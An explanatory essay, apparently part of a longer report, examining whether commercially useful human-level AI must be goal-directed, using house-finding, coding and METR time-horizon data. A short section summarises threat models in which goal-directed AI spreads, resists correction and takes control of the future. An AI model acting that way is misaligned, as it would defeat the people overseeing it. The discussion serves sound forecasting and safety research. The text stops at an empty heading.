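# Does economically valuable human-level AI have to be goal-directed? The argument from coding, real-estate pricing, customer service and article writing

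## The argument in five steps

A familiar argument in AI forecasting holds that the commercial development of AI will almost certainly produce systems that pursue goals. On this argument, AI makes money by doing work that people are now paid to do. Much of that work consists of bringing about a result over several steps, and a system that can do this can pursue a goal. Demand for the work is therefore enough to produce such systems, even if nobody wants them for their own sake.

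A client might ask for a house worth more than its asking price. One kind of system lists the usual signs of a low price, such as a hurried seller or a badly photographed listing, and suggests some neighbourhoods, but leaves the search to the client. Another kind does the search itself. It collects current listings, estimates what each house would sell for, and ranks the houses by the gap between estimate and asking price. If the top house turns out to have a cracked foundation, the system rules it out and moves on to the next. If a listing omits the floor area, the system looks for the figure in public records. It stops when it has found a house that fits the request or has good grounds to report that there is none.

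A tool returns information or a recommendation and leaves the choice and the action to a person. An agent chooses and carries out actions itself, observes the results and continues. One product can be both. The house-finder is an agent while it searches, but it is a tool for the purchase as long as the client decides whether to bid. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a similar case in which a user asks an assistant for help baking a good chocolate cake that night, and the assistant works out the ingredients and finds vendors.

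### From text prediction to action

Both kinds of system now usually have a language model at their core. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training procedure then adjusts the values so that the piece that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions and complete tasks. To produce text, the software picks a likely next piece, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

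Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it toward those that earned a higher score. Reinforcement learning can score the result of an attempt, such as whether software passed its tests or whether a chosen house met the client's conditions, whereas text prediction favours text that resembles what people have written. The model can then improve at sequences of steps that lead to good results, even where no person wrote out those steps for it to copy.

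A language model on its own only produces text. It can act when an agent program (often called a scaffold), which is ordinary software, calls it in a loop. The program sends the model the task, a description of the available tools (such as a web search or a database of listings) and a record of everything so far. The model's output names a tool and an input for it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the output marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. The same model can therefore answer a client's question in a chat window or search the listings as part of an agent program. *AI may pursue goals*, an introductory article from AISafety.info, points to two early products that act in this way: OpenAI's Operator, which types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser, and the "computer use" feature of Anthropic's model Claude.

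### What counts as human-level

Human-level AI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do for pay, about as well as a competent person. Work is economically valuable if someone would pay for it. Both definitions are less precise than they seem, and writers on the subject have defined the terms differently.

AI Impacts (2014), a reference page from a research group that studies how AI may develop, describes cases that make "human-level" hard to define. Suppose AI replaces every hairdresser with haircuts that are slightly worse but much cheaper. If that doesn't count as human-level, machines could displace all human workers without ever reaching human level. If it does count, it is hard to say where to draw the line. Or suppose a few diners insist on human waiters. AI would then fail to meet a definition that requires it to replace people in every useful occupation, but for an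 unimportant reason, which is one reason to say "most" work rather than all.

The definitions differ more sharply on cost. AI Impacts asks whether a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is human-level, and separates "human-level at any cost" from "human-level at human cost". Surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 required machines to accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". OpenAI's charter sets no cost condition in defining artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (The charter dates from 2018, and newer company principles give AGI less prominence, according to Heise's news report *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).) A house-finder that costs more to run than the client saves on the house will have no customers, however well it plans,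 so the steps of the argument that concern commercial demand require AI at something like human cost.

The words "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's definition are also a problem, because a highly autonomous system that does paid work is already close to being a system that pursues goals. An argument that began from this definition would come close to assuming its conclusion. The definition of human-level AI given above leaves autonomy out, so the need for it has to come from the premises. In *The Art of Wanting*, the computer scientist Bau (2026) also objects that OpenAI's definition makes AGI a question of money. He writes that, measured in dollars, he could believe that AI can already do most of the work people are paid for today, and that it may have crossed the threshold a year or two ago. On that reading, the argument concerns existing systems as much as future ones.

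### The premises

The argument can now go into numbered form.

1. Human-level AI is valuable mainly because it can do paid work.
2. Doing much of that work well requires planning toward a goal.
3. No substitute that lacks this capability does the same work as well.
4. A system with the capability will pursue goals when people use it.
5. Developers who can build such systems will build them.

Conclusion: goal-pursuing AI is a near-inevitable product of AI development.

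*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, opens with a closely related argument. Its first two premises are that it will become possible and affordable to build capable planning systems, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The five steps above analyse those incentives.

Premise 1 is that the economic value of human-level AI would come mainly from doing work that people are now paid to do. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is It That People Do?*, an essay on the range of human work, observes that most of the effects people expect from AI involve things somebody already gets paid to do, from advancing science to generating misinformation and conducting cyberattacks. The essay also grants that an AI with the skills for a job might not get the job, since people may prefer, for example,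 a human therapist. The word "mainly" in the premise allows for such cases, and for uses of AI that replace no one's work.

Planning, in premise 2, means choosing actions by predicting their results and comparing those results with a goal. Carlsmith argues that this is a powerful and general way to get a particular outcome, especially in a complex and unfamiliar setting with little room for trial and error. House buyers, for example, don't buy ten houses to find out which one was cheap. His own examples are larger (creating and selling products, running scientific experiments, achieving political aims), and he finds the same structure in the smaller tasks inside them, such as gathering information or allocating resources.

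Premise 2 is about the work, not about who plans it. The client could plan the house search and use software only for the pieces, such as an estimate or a document. Grace (2022) describes this division of labour in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). She writes that a system without goals might do almost the same intellectual work, but an agent such as a person would have to look at the objective, decide what should happen next and ask the system for that. On her account, goal-directedness adds the automation of this higher-level strategy. Premise 3 is the claim that arrangements of this kind, and any others that leave the planning capability out of the AI, give worse results. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* makes the same claim in a parenthesis,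 saying that some goal-directed behaviour is likely to be worth paying for and that systems without goals will not be able to replace it.

Premise 4 moves from having a capability to using it. A system has goal-directed capability if it can bring about a specified outcome through several steps, changing course when obstacles appear. It is a goal-pursuing system while it is working toward an outcome, whoever set that outcome. The house-finder has the capability even when idle, and becomes a goal-pursuing system when the client sets it to work. The premise does not imply that the system keeps any goal after the search ends. A goal that persists across tasks and instructions is a standing goal, and none of the five premises refers to one. Carlsmith draws similar boundaries. For him, a system can count as a planner once it has a task, even if it has no objectives between tasks. A model that only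 writes an excellent business plan on request does not count, because it is not producing the plan to advance an objective of its own.

Premise 5 moves the argument from demand to supply. *AI may pursue goals* names efficiency, profit and competition as the pressures on developers, and adds that some people will build agents for private reasons or "for the heck of it". The premise does not require customers to care whether AI has goals. Carlsmith compares the situation to a market for tables in which the cheapest material is flammable wood. Buyers might pay just as much for a table that does not burn, but there is still an incentive, in his sense, to make flammable tables.

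The five steps don't depend on other reasons to expect goal-pursuing AI. Training might produce goal-directed systems that nobody intended, and AI Impacts also lists "coherence arguments", according to which a system that already has some goals may become more consistent in pursuing them over time. Carlsmith considers the possibility of accidental planners too, but he puts the most weight on usefulness, the reason set out in the five premises.

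The conclusion is that development will produce some goal-pursuing systems, not that every advanced system will be one. Carlsmith himself expects any planning systems to arrive among a wide variety of systems that do not plan. Calling this outcome "near-inevitable" also requires high confidence in every premise. If each of the five premises had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 59 per cent. For that overall chance to reach 90 per cent, each premise would need a chance of about 98 per cent.

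### Three strengths of "requires"

Most of the disagreement about premise 2 is about the word "requires", which can mean at least three things. How much a writer has to prove in the rest of the argument depends on which meaning they intend.

On the strongest reading, planning is **logically required**, meaning that no system could do the work without it. A single conceivable counterexample refutes this, such as an impossibly large table that stores a suitable response for every situation a house-hunter might meet. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah rejects a similar claim about superintelligent systems. He points out that one can write algorithms that select actions without searching through the options and rating their consequences, so intelligence does not logically entail goals. He still thinks it quite likely that superintelligent systems would be goal-directed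 by default, because of economic efficiency.

Planning may instead be **required in practice at human level**. On this view, the table of responses is conceivable but nobody could build it, and every system that people can build to the standard of a competent professional would plan. This is a claim about engineering, so whether it is true depends on the available techniques and the standard of work, and could vary by occupation. Carlsmith notes that translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning, at least at the level of performance he saw in 2021.

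On the weakest reading of premise 2, planning is **merely helpful**. A system that plans finds better houses, or finds them sooner, but one that does not plan still gives acceptable service. Jessica Taylor's *A case for AI alignment being difficult* is close to this reading. She writes that multiplying large numbers needs no reasoning about consequences, but that such reasoning is likely to help on complex problems once a system is capable enough. If that is all premise 2 means, the argument depends on premises 3 and 5. The advantage must be large enough that the alternatives really are worse, and developers must think it outweighs the drawbacks.

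Writers do not always choose among these readings. Carlsmith, for example, says that many tasks "require or substantially benefit from" planning and an understanding of the wider situation, which covers both the practical reading and the weak one. He is also wary of inferring what a task requires from how people do it, and he thinks such inferences about AI have a quite poor record. He writes that it was unclear whether the systems that could write complex code or play the strategy game StarCraft at the time were planning at all, though one might have expected both tasks to demand high-level planning.

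### Why forecasters care

This conclusion is the first step in a longer argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. In AI Impacts' version, some superhuman systems will be goal-directed, the outcomes they aim for will probably be as bad as human extinction, and they will be competent enough to achieve those outcomes or at least to take control of the future from people. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reduces the argument to two claims, that transformative AI (AI that would change society on the scale of an industrial revolution) will be agentic and that agentic transformative AI will seek power.

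Goals matter to this argument because they could make a failure harder to contain. A capable system with a badly chosen objective might try to spread and to resist the people correcting it, since power and continued operation are useful for a great many objectives. Contamination from a melted-down nuclear plant, as Carlsmith observes, is not trying to do either. A reader can accept all five premises without accepting any of this. Grace doubts that the later steps follow from the kind of goal-directedness companies would pay for. Carlsmith also considered the opening step much more likely than the final outcome. In 2021 he put the chance that the relevant planning systems would be feasible by 2070 at about 65 per cent, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from them by that date at about 5 per cent. A year later he raised the second figure to more than 10 per cent.

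But the danger argument would be easiest to stop at its first step. Carlsmith writes that he would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if systems that plan with an understanding of their situation turned out not to be uniquely useful for the tasks people want done.

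## What "goal-directed" means

The five premises rely on two different ideas of goal pursuit: goal-directed capability, which concerns what a system gets done, and planning, which concerns how it does it. Premise 2 connects the two, so it would be trivial if they were the same. Economists and decision theorists use a third idea, maximising a single function. All three apply to a person planning a holiday, but some very simple machines fit one idea and not another.

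### Three definitions

On the **behavioural** definition, a system is directed at an outcome if it keeps reaching that outcome when the obstacles change. An observer can test this without examining the system's internals, by blocking a route or removing information and checking whether the system still reaches the outcome. Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* explains that this approach is appealing because we attribute goals to things to predict what they will do in new situations. Anyone who knows that a house-finder is looking for an underpriced house can predict that it will try to find the floor area if it is missing, without knowing its code.

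On the **mechanistic** definition, a system is goal-directed if it predicts the results of candidate actions, scores them and picks the best. The usual formula is

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here a is a candidate action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the predicted probability of that outcome if the system takes that action, and V(o) is the outcome's score. The sum is the action's expected value, and a* is the action that maximizes it.

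Suppose a route finder has to get a driver to a train. Catching the train scores 10, and waiting for the next one scores 2. The system predicts that the motorway gives a 0.7 chance of arriving in time and the back road a 0.9 chance. The motorway is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and the back road is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so the system picks the back road. Ten minutes later it receives a report that a level crossing ahead will stay shut until after the train has left. Carrying on is now worth only 2. A link road to the motorway still gives a 0.6 chance of catching the train, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so the system switches to the link road.

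The example also shows how much the choice matters. At the start, picking the wrong road would have lost the driver 1.6 points. If the driver hardly minded waiting, so that a missed train scored 9, the same mistake would have lost only 0.2.

Carlsmith uses a looser version of the mechanistic definition, which he calls "agentic planning". A system engages in it if it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The system only has to do something close enough to planning that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans. It does not have to run the formula above or store its objective as an explicit function. Nor does it have to plan all the time, just as people do not plan when they pull a hand away from a hot stove.

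On the **utility-maximisation** definition, a system is goal-directed if it always acts to maximise one function, its utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of events. Unless the function is restricted in some way, every system meets this definition. For any system, we can list what it does in every situation and define a function that assigns 1 to any course of events in which it does exactly those things, and 0 to all others. The system maximises that function. A stone, for instance, maximises a function that assigns 1 to its lying still and 0 to anything else. Random behaviour also qualifies, because any action maximises a function that gives every outcome the same number. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that one may be able to assign a utility function and a set of beliefs even to a purely random policy (a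 policy is a rule for choosing actions).

The definition becomes informative once we limit the functions in advance. We could require the function to score states of the world rather than the system's own movements, to have a short description, and to stay the same from one situation to the next. A string of bad purchases would then refute the claim that "this system maximises the client's savings". It is hard to say exactly which functions to allow. Shah wants "human well-being" to count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" not to count, but he admits he has no theory that separates them. Coherence arguments also need such a restriction, because any behaviour is consistent with maximising some function.

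One proposal combines the behavioural definition with the utility one. MacDermott and colleagues measure how well an observer could predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimises a given function. A mouse that always heads for the cheese gets a high score, and one that wanders at random gets the lowest. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) includes a counterexample in which a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Every path is then optimal, so the measure can't distinguish wandering from pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues' proof that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect partly answers this, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as "affecting" depends on how the modeller describes the situation.

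Their broader objection is that a goal can be described at different levels of detail. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and the same run through the maze fits all three. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score only measures how well a particular model fits a system. This is less of a problem for paid work, because the client names the outcome and an observer can check whether the system delivers it. It matters more for predicting what the system will do where the client's request leaves something open.

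### Hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to six systems, restricting the third to reasonably simple functions of the outcome.

| System | Reaches the outcome when obstacles change | Predicts and scores the results of actions | Maximises a simple function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Within a narrow range | No | Roughly, for temperature at the sensor |
| Route finder | Yes, if somebody follows the directions | Yes | Yes, for travel time on its map |
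| Chess program | On the board only | Yes | Roughly, for results under the rules |
| Minimax player | Yes, even under new rules | Yes | Yes, for winning |
| Lookup table with the same moves | Only under the old rules | No | Only under the old rules |
| Language model instructed to reach a goal | Often | Hard to tell from its output | Roughly, with lapses |

A thermostat compares a temperature reading with a setting and switches the heating on or off. The heating runs for longer if somebody opens a window, which looks like persistence, but a candle held under the sensor will leave the room cold. The thermostat never predicts what the heating will do. Carlsmith therefore excludes thermostats, along with bottle caps, balls rolling downhill and forest fires. Fires are an awkward case for the behavioural definition because they fairly reliably produce a certain kind of outcome and get past many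 obstacles.

A chess program has the opposite problem. It easily meets the mechanistic definition, because it looks many moves ahead and adapts to whatever its opponent plays. But it models only the game, so if somebody knocks over the physical board, it keeps calculating moves for the position in its memory. Whether this counts as a failure to pursue its goal depends on what the goal is. The fallen pieces are a serious obstacle to beating the person across the table, but they are irrelevant to reaching a winning position under the rules.

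Carlsmith says a planner has "strategic awareness" if its model of the world is broad enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a planner could answer a question like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person could, and would use the same model to plan. The Go program AlphaGo plans without strategic awareness, and in 2021 Carlsmith thought the same was true of self-driving cars. Premise 2 requires only planning, not strategic awareness, and how much of the world a planner has to model depends on the job.

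Shah illustrates the difference between behaviour and mechanism with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, which works through the possible continuations of the game, assumes that the opponent always replies with the best move, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. The two programs play identically until somebody reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The minimax program applies the new rules and still plays perfectly, while the table program keeps making lines and loses.

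A behavioural test therefore reveals a large difference between these programs if the tester varies the rules, but none if the tester varies only the opponent. This matters for paid work because a designer could list every variation in advance for some jobs but not for others. However, Shah thinks search is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. A program could search for actions whose names start with A, and many people pursue goals although no explicit goal in their brains selects their actions.

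A language model is harder to classify. A model instructed to book the cheapest refundable flight may write out three options, compare their prices and choose one, which seems to fit the mechanistic definition. But the model learned from text in which people reason this way, so the written comparison might not be what produces the choice. The model might also compare options internally without writing anything down. Carlsmith wrote that a system like GPT-3, an early large language model, could be doing something like planning as it generates text, and that its output might not show whether it is.

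Goal-directedness is a matter of degree, and treating it as all or nothing causes some of the difficulty. Systems differ in how many options they consider, how far ahead they predict, how wide a range of situations they can handle and how long they keep an aim. A system can rank high on one of these and low on another. A route finder, for example, considers a huge number of routes but only one kind of action, and it keeps its destination only until the trip ends.

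### Where the system ends

The answer also depends on what we count as part of the system. On its own, the route finder only returns directions, which makes it a tool. Together with a driver who follows them, it forms a system that gets to the station even when roads are closed. If the same software steers the car, it plans in the same way, but the product is now an agent.

Somebody had to fill in the lookup table, perhaps by running minimax on every position and recording the results. The process that produced the table compared consequences, even though the table itself does not. When a commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* raised this point, Shah agreed that some goal or specification must have determined the table's moves, but added that it need not be inside the AI system. When the rules are reversed, the table can't plan moves for the new game, and its author is no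 longer there to do it.

For a modern AI product, we can draw the boundary of the system in at least three places: around the language model, around the model and the agent program that calls it in a loop, or around both of these and the person who approves each step. A single call to the model may only suggest a search term, but over a hundred calls, with a record of what has failed so far, the model and agent program together may work steadily towards an outcome. Carlsmith's definition allows for this, because a planner can consist of many interacting parts that do not plan. But if a programmer has written out every step in advance and the model only fills in the blanks, the programmer has chosen the steps.

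For the five premises, the most useful definition of the system is everything that runs without a person between the client's request and the result. Premise 3 then depends on whether the planning can happen outside that system without making the result worse.

Under premise 4, it does not matter whose goal the system pursues. Shah originally did not count systems as goal-directed if they behave as if they had goals only because they follow another agent. After criticism in the comments, he said he would no longer call such systems "not goal-directed", though he still considered the distinction important.

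### What success implies about the inside

Behaviour is easier to observe than mechanism, so it would help to know what behaviour implies about mechanism. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each result.

The assumptions are that the environment has a finite number of states and the agent can see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. It receives its goals from outside. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.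 With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90 per cent as often as a perfect agent.

Under these conditions the agent's choices alone determine an estimate of every transition probability P, and the error of the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.24 at depth 11 and about 0.07 at depth 101. An agent that can handle longer sequences must therefore have learned a more accurate model. This holds even for an agent that fails most of the time, as long as the sequences are long enough.

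In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices that resemble bets. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The agent has to push it 100 times, and its early actions commit it to one of two ways of succeeding, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. When r is small, a competent agent chooses "more than r". As r increases, it switches to "at most r" somewhere near 70. An experimenter who finds the switching point learns roughly how often the door opens, although the agent never reported a probability. A less competent agent may switch a little early or late, which is why the error grows with δ.

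Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem gives only limited support for premise 2. It shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but Richens and colleagues state that it does not show the agent using that model to plan. The proof holds for any architecture, including a lookup table large enough to list a good action for every goal and every history. Such a table would have to contain the facts about the environment, but it would pick actions without comparing their consequences. Of the three operations in the mechanistic definition (predicting, scoring and picking), the theorem bears only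 on what a system needs for predicting.

The first theorem also requires competence across a family of goals, which makes it more relevant to human-level AI as a general worker than to a product that does one job. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that agents that aim only at the next state need no world model, since the probabilities can't be inferred even from perfect behaviour of that kind. The world model in the first theorem can also leave out rare events. And because the agent receives its goals from outside, the proof has no bearing on whether it has any goals of its own.

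The least realistic assumption for office work is that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and its proof needs a narrower set of goals.

### Attempts at measurement

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness in language models directly. The main difficulty is separating it from ability, because a system that fails to reach a goal may be unable to do so or may not be making full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities for the goal it has been set. Their score is

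(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

A score of 0 means that the model did no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that it made full use of its abilities, so a weak model can score 1 on a task it does badly. Suppose random choices would build a tower of 15 centimetres, the model's abilities would allow 18, and it builds 17. Its score is then about 0.67.

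Everitt and colleagues split larger tasks into parts and tested each part separately to estimate how well a model's abilities would let it do the whole task. The tasks used three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but only with a noisy instrument whose typical error was a tenth of the block's height. In another, the model had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks.

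Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower from its first readings. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap between ability and performance somewhat but did not close it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model.

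These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how current systems would do. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. Training may also have rewarded short answers, so a model that stops measuring early could be balancing two aims.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal workings. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, move one square at a time through 300 grids with walls, with ten attempts at each. The model saw the whole grid as text. On the smallest grids, 7 squares on a side, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest, 15 on a side. With no walls, all its moves were optimal, but in full mazes 66.6 per cent were. Rotating or mirroring a grid,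 or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key and a locked door that blocked the way. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who knew only the stated goal would have predicted most of the model's moves, but not its tendency to go for the key.

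They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were right for about 70 per cent of squares, placing the model and the goal in roughly the right area but showing the walls less clearly. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal picture of the maze. A similar probe correctly predicted the model's next move 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and all of its next five moves 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

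This is incomplete evidence that the model is goal-directed under the mechanistic definition. The real grid explained the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed one did. Arghal and colleagues also could not reliably change the model's behaviour by editing the internal activity of a single layer at the places where the probe had found the map. So the model contains the information, as Richens's theorem suggests a capable agent would, but it is unclear how much the model uses it to choose its moves.

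### Four questions to ask of a job

Because of these difficulties, asking whether a whole occupation "needs goals" is unhelpful. Four narrower questions are easier to answer. A travel agent who has to get a client to a wedding abroad can serve as an example.

1. **What does prediction alone achieve?** A system that only produces likely text or estimates can still do a good deal. It can draft a typical itinerary, estimate the usual fare and list the documents that such a trip requires.

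2. **Which step needs a choice by consequences?** Suppose the client's visa has not arrived and the cheap fare expires tonight. Somebody has to compare what happens if they buy now with what happens if they wait, and the usual practice of other travellers may be a poor guide to this client's case.

3. **Who makes that choice?** It could be the AI, a person or fixed software. The AI could book the ticket itself, or it could set out the options for the client to decide. A programmer could also have written a rule in advance, such as "never buy a non-refundable ticket before the visa arrives".

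4. **What is lost without it?** The fixed rule costs the client some money on most trips and works well enough. It does worse when the last refundable seat has gone and the wedding is on Saturday.

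## Writing complex software

Most professional programming consists of changing programs that people already rely on. Suppose a company's invoicing program has grown to several hundred thousand lines of code. Each invoice is either paid or unpaid, but the sales team asks for a way to let customers pay in instalments.

### One change from request to release

The programmer first reads the code and finds that the program stores payment as a single yes-or-no value on each invoice. A search finds sixty places that use this value, including the reminder emails, the monthly tax report and an export that customers load into their own accounting software. Replacing the value with an amount is the obvious solution but would break the export, so the programmer decides to keep the value, add a separate list of payments, and switch the value to "paid" when the payments reach the total. This plan determines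 the order of the work, since the list has to exist before the program can add up the payments.

After the edits, the programmer runs the automated tests, short programs that each run part of the code and check the result. Fourteen of three thousand fail. Twelve check a screen whose wording has changed, so the programmer updates those tests. The other two concern the tax report. After an hour of tracing, the programmer finds that the report assigns all of an invoice's tax to the month the invoice became "paid". If a customer paid over a year, the report would show no tax for eleven months and then all of it at once. Tax wasn't part of the request, but the finance team explains that it has to be counted with each payment, so the programmer adds rewriting the report to the plan. For the release, the programmer converts the existing invoices, turns the feature on for a few customers first and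 keeps a way to turn it off.

A model that only predicts text can do a lot of the work of writing complex software. For example, it can write a list of payments and a function that adds them up, because thousands of programs contain both. It can also write tests in the style of the existing tests.

When a test fails, the programmer can edit the test to accept the new output or change the code. Either removes the error message, so the programmer has to choose by consequences. Editing the test was right for the twelve tests about the screen but would have been a serious mistake for the two about tax. The only way to tell is to work out how each option affects the customers' figures.

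An AI agent could make that choice, or a person could after reading the AI's diagnosis. Fixed software can do part of the job. Many companies run a program that rejects any change with a failing test, which stops the bad release but doesn't pick the remedy.

How much the company loses without such choices depends on the change. A fixed search-and-replace tool can rename a function throughout a program well, even though the edit is huge. But a list of steps written on the first day of the instalments project would have left out the tax report, and the work would have stopped at the failing tests until somebody made a new plan.

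### Code completion

A system can be quite valuable to programmers without this kind of planning. With code completion, the programmer types the name of a function, the model predicts the lines that probably follow, and the programmer accepts them or keeps typing. The model doesn't need to plan beyond the next few lines, because the programmer has already decided what the function is for and will judge whether the suggestion fits.

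Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimate that completion tools raised the number of changes developers saved ("commits") by 40 per cent. Some valuable software work therefore doesn't require planning, so premise 2 has to be about larger jobs.

Coding agents take on more of those jobs. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) lists four differences from earlier assistants: agents finish tasks without continuous guidance, work across many files, break a requirement into subtasks, and mostly deliver pull requests instead of suggestions within a line. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main program. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the cumulative gain in commits rises to 140 per cent with agents that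 work alongside the developer and to 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

### How errors add up

Long jobs are hard partly because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a change takes 100 steps, an AI gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake that remains ruins the result. The chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the AI notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and the chance of success rises to about 90 per cent. In general,

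P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

where e is the chance of a mistake at each step, r is the share of mistakes that the AI repairs, and n is the number of steps. With e at 1 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Share of mistakes repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |

An AI that never checked its work could also reach 90 per cent on the 100-step job, but it would have to know enough to make only a tenth as many mistakes as an AI that catches nine in ten of its own. To catch an error, a system has to compare what it produced with what it was supposed to produce, so it needs some representation of the goal, even if that is only a set of tests.

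A system can check its results against a goal without planning, as a thermostat does. A coding system could use the tests without diagnosing its mistakes, by discarding each failed attempt and starting again. This works quite well on the 100-step job, where five independent attempts, with a perfect final test and no repairs, give a 90 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. For the same chance on the 1,000-step job, the system would need about 53,000 attempts, but only five if it repaired nine in ten mistakes along the way.

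Starting again from the last good step would take less work, but it is only possible if each step is checked and mistakes show up where they occur. The instalments project met neither condition. The fault appeared in a tax report that the programmer hadn't touched, and finding the cause meant reasoning about how one part of the program affected another.

The formula also overstates the benefit of checking, because it treats mistakes in writing code and mistakes in checking it as independent. A programmer who misunderstands how tax works will write the wrong code and then approve it, and an AI that reviews its own work can likewise repeat its misreading.

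### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so an AI with a three-hour horizon may take more or less than three hours itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at 50 and 80 per cent success, based on more than a hundred software tasks.

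Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, explains the method. METR has people do the tasks and records their times. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, usually inside METR's own agent program. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success to near-certain failure as the logarithm of the human time rises. One way to write it is

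P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 50 per cent horizon has grown fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts it at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

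METR itself distrusts these last figures. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the tasks it had at the time. It is well established that AI can now do much longer software tasks than in 2023, but much less certain whether progress sped up in early 2026.

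### What the gap between 50 and 80 per cent suggests

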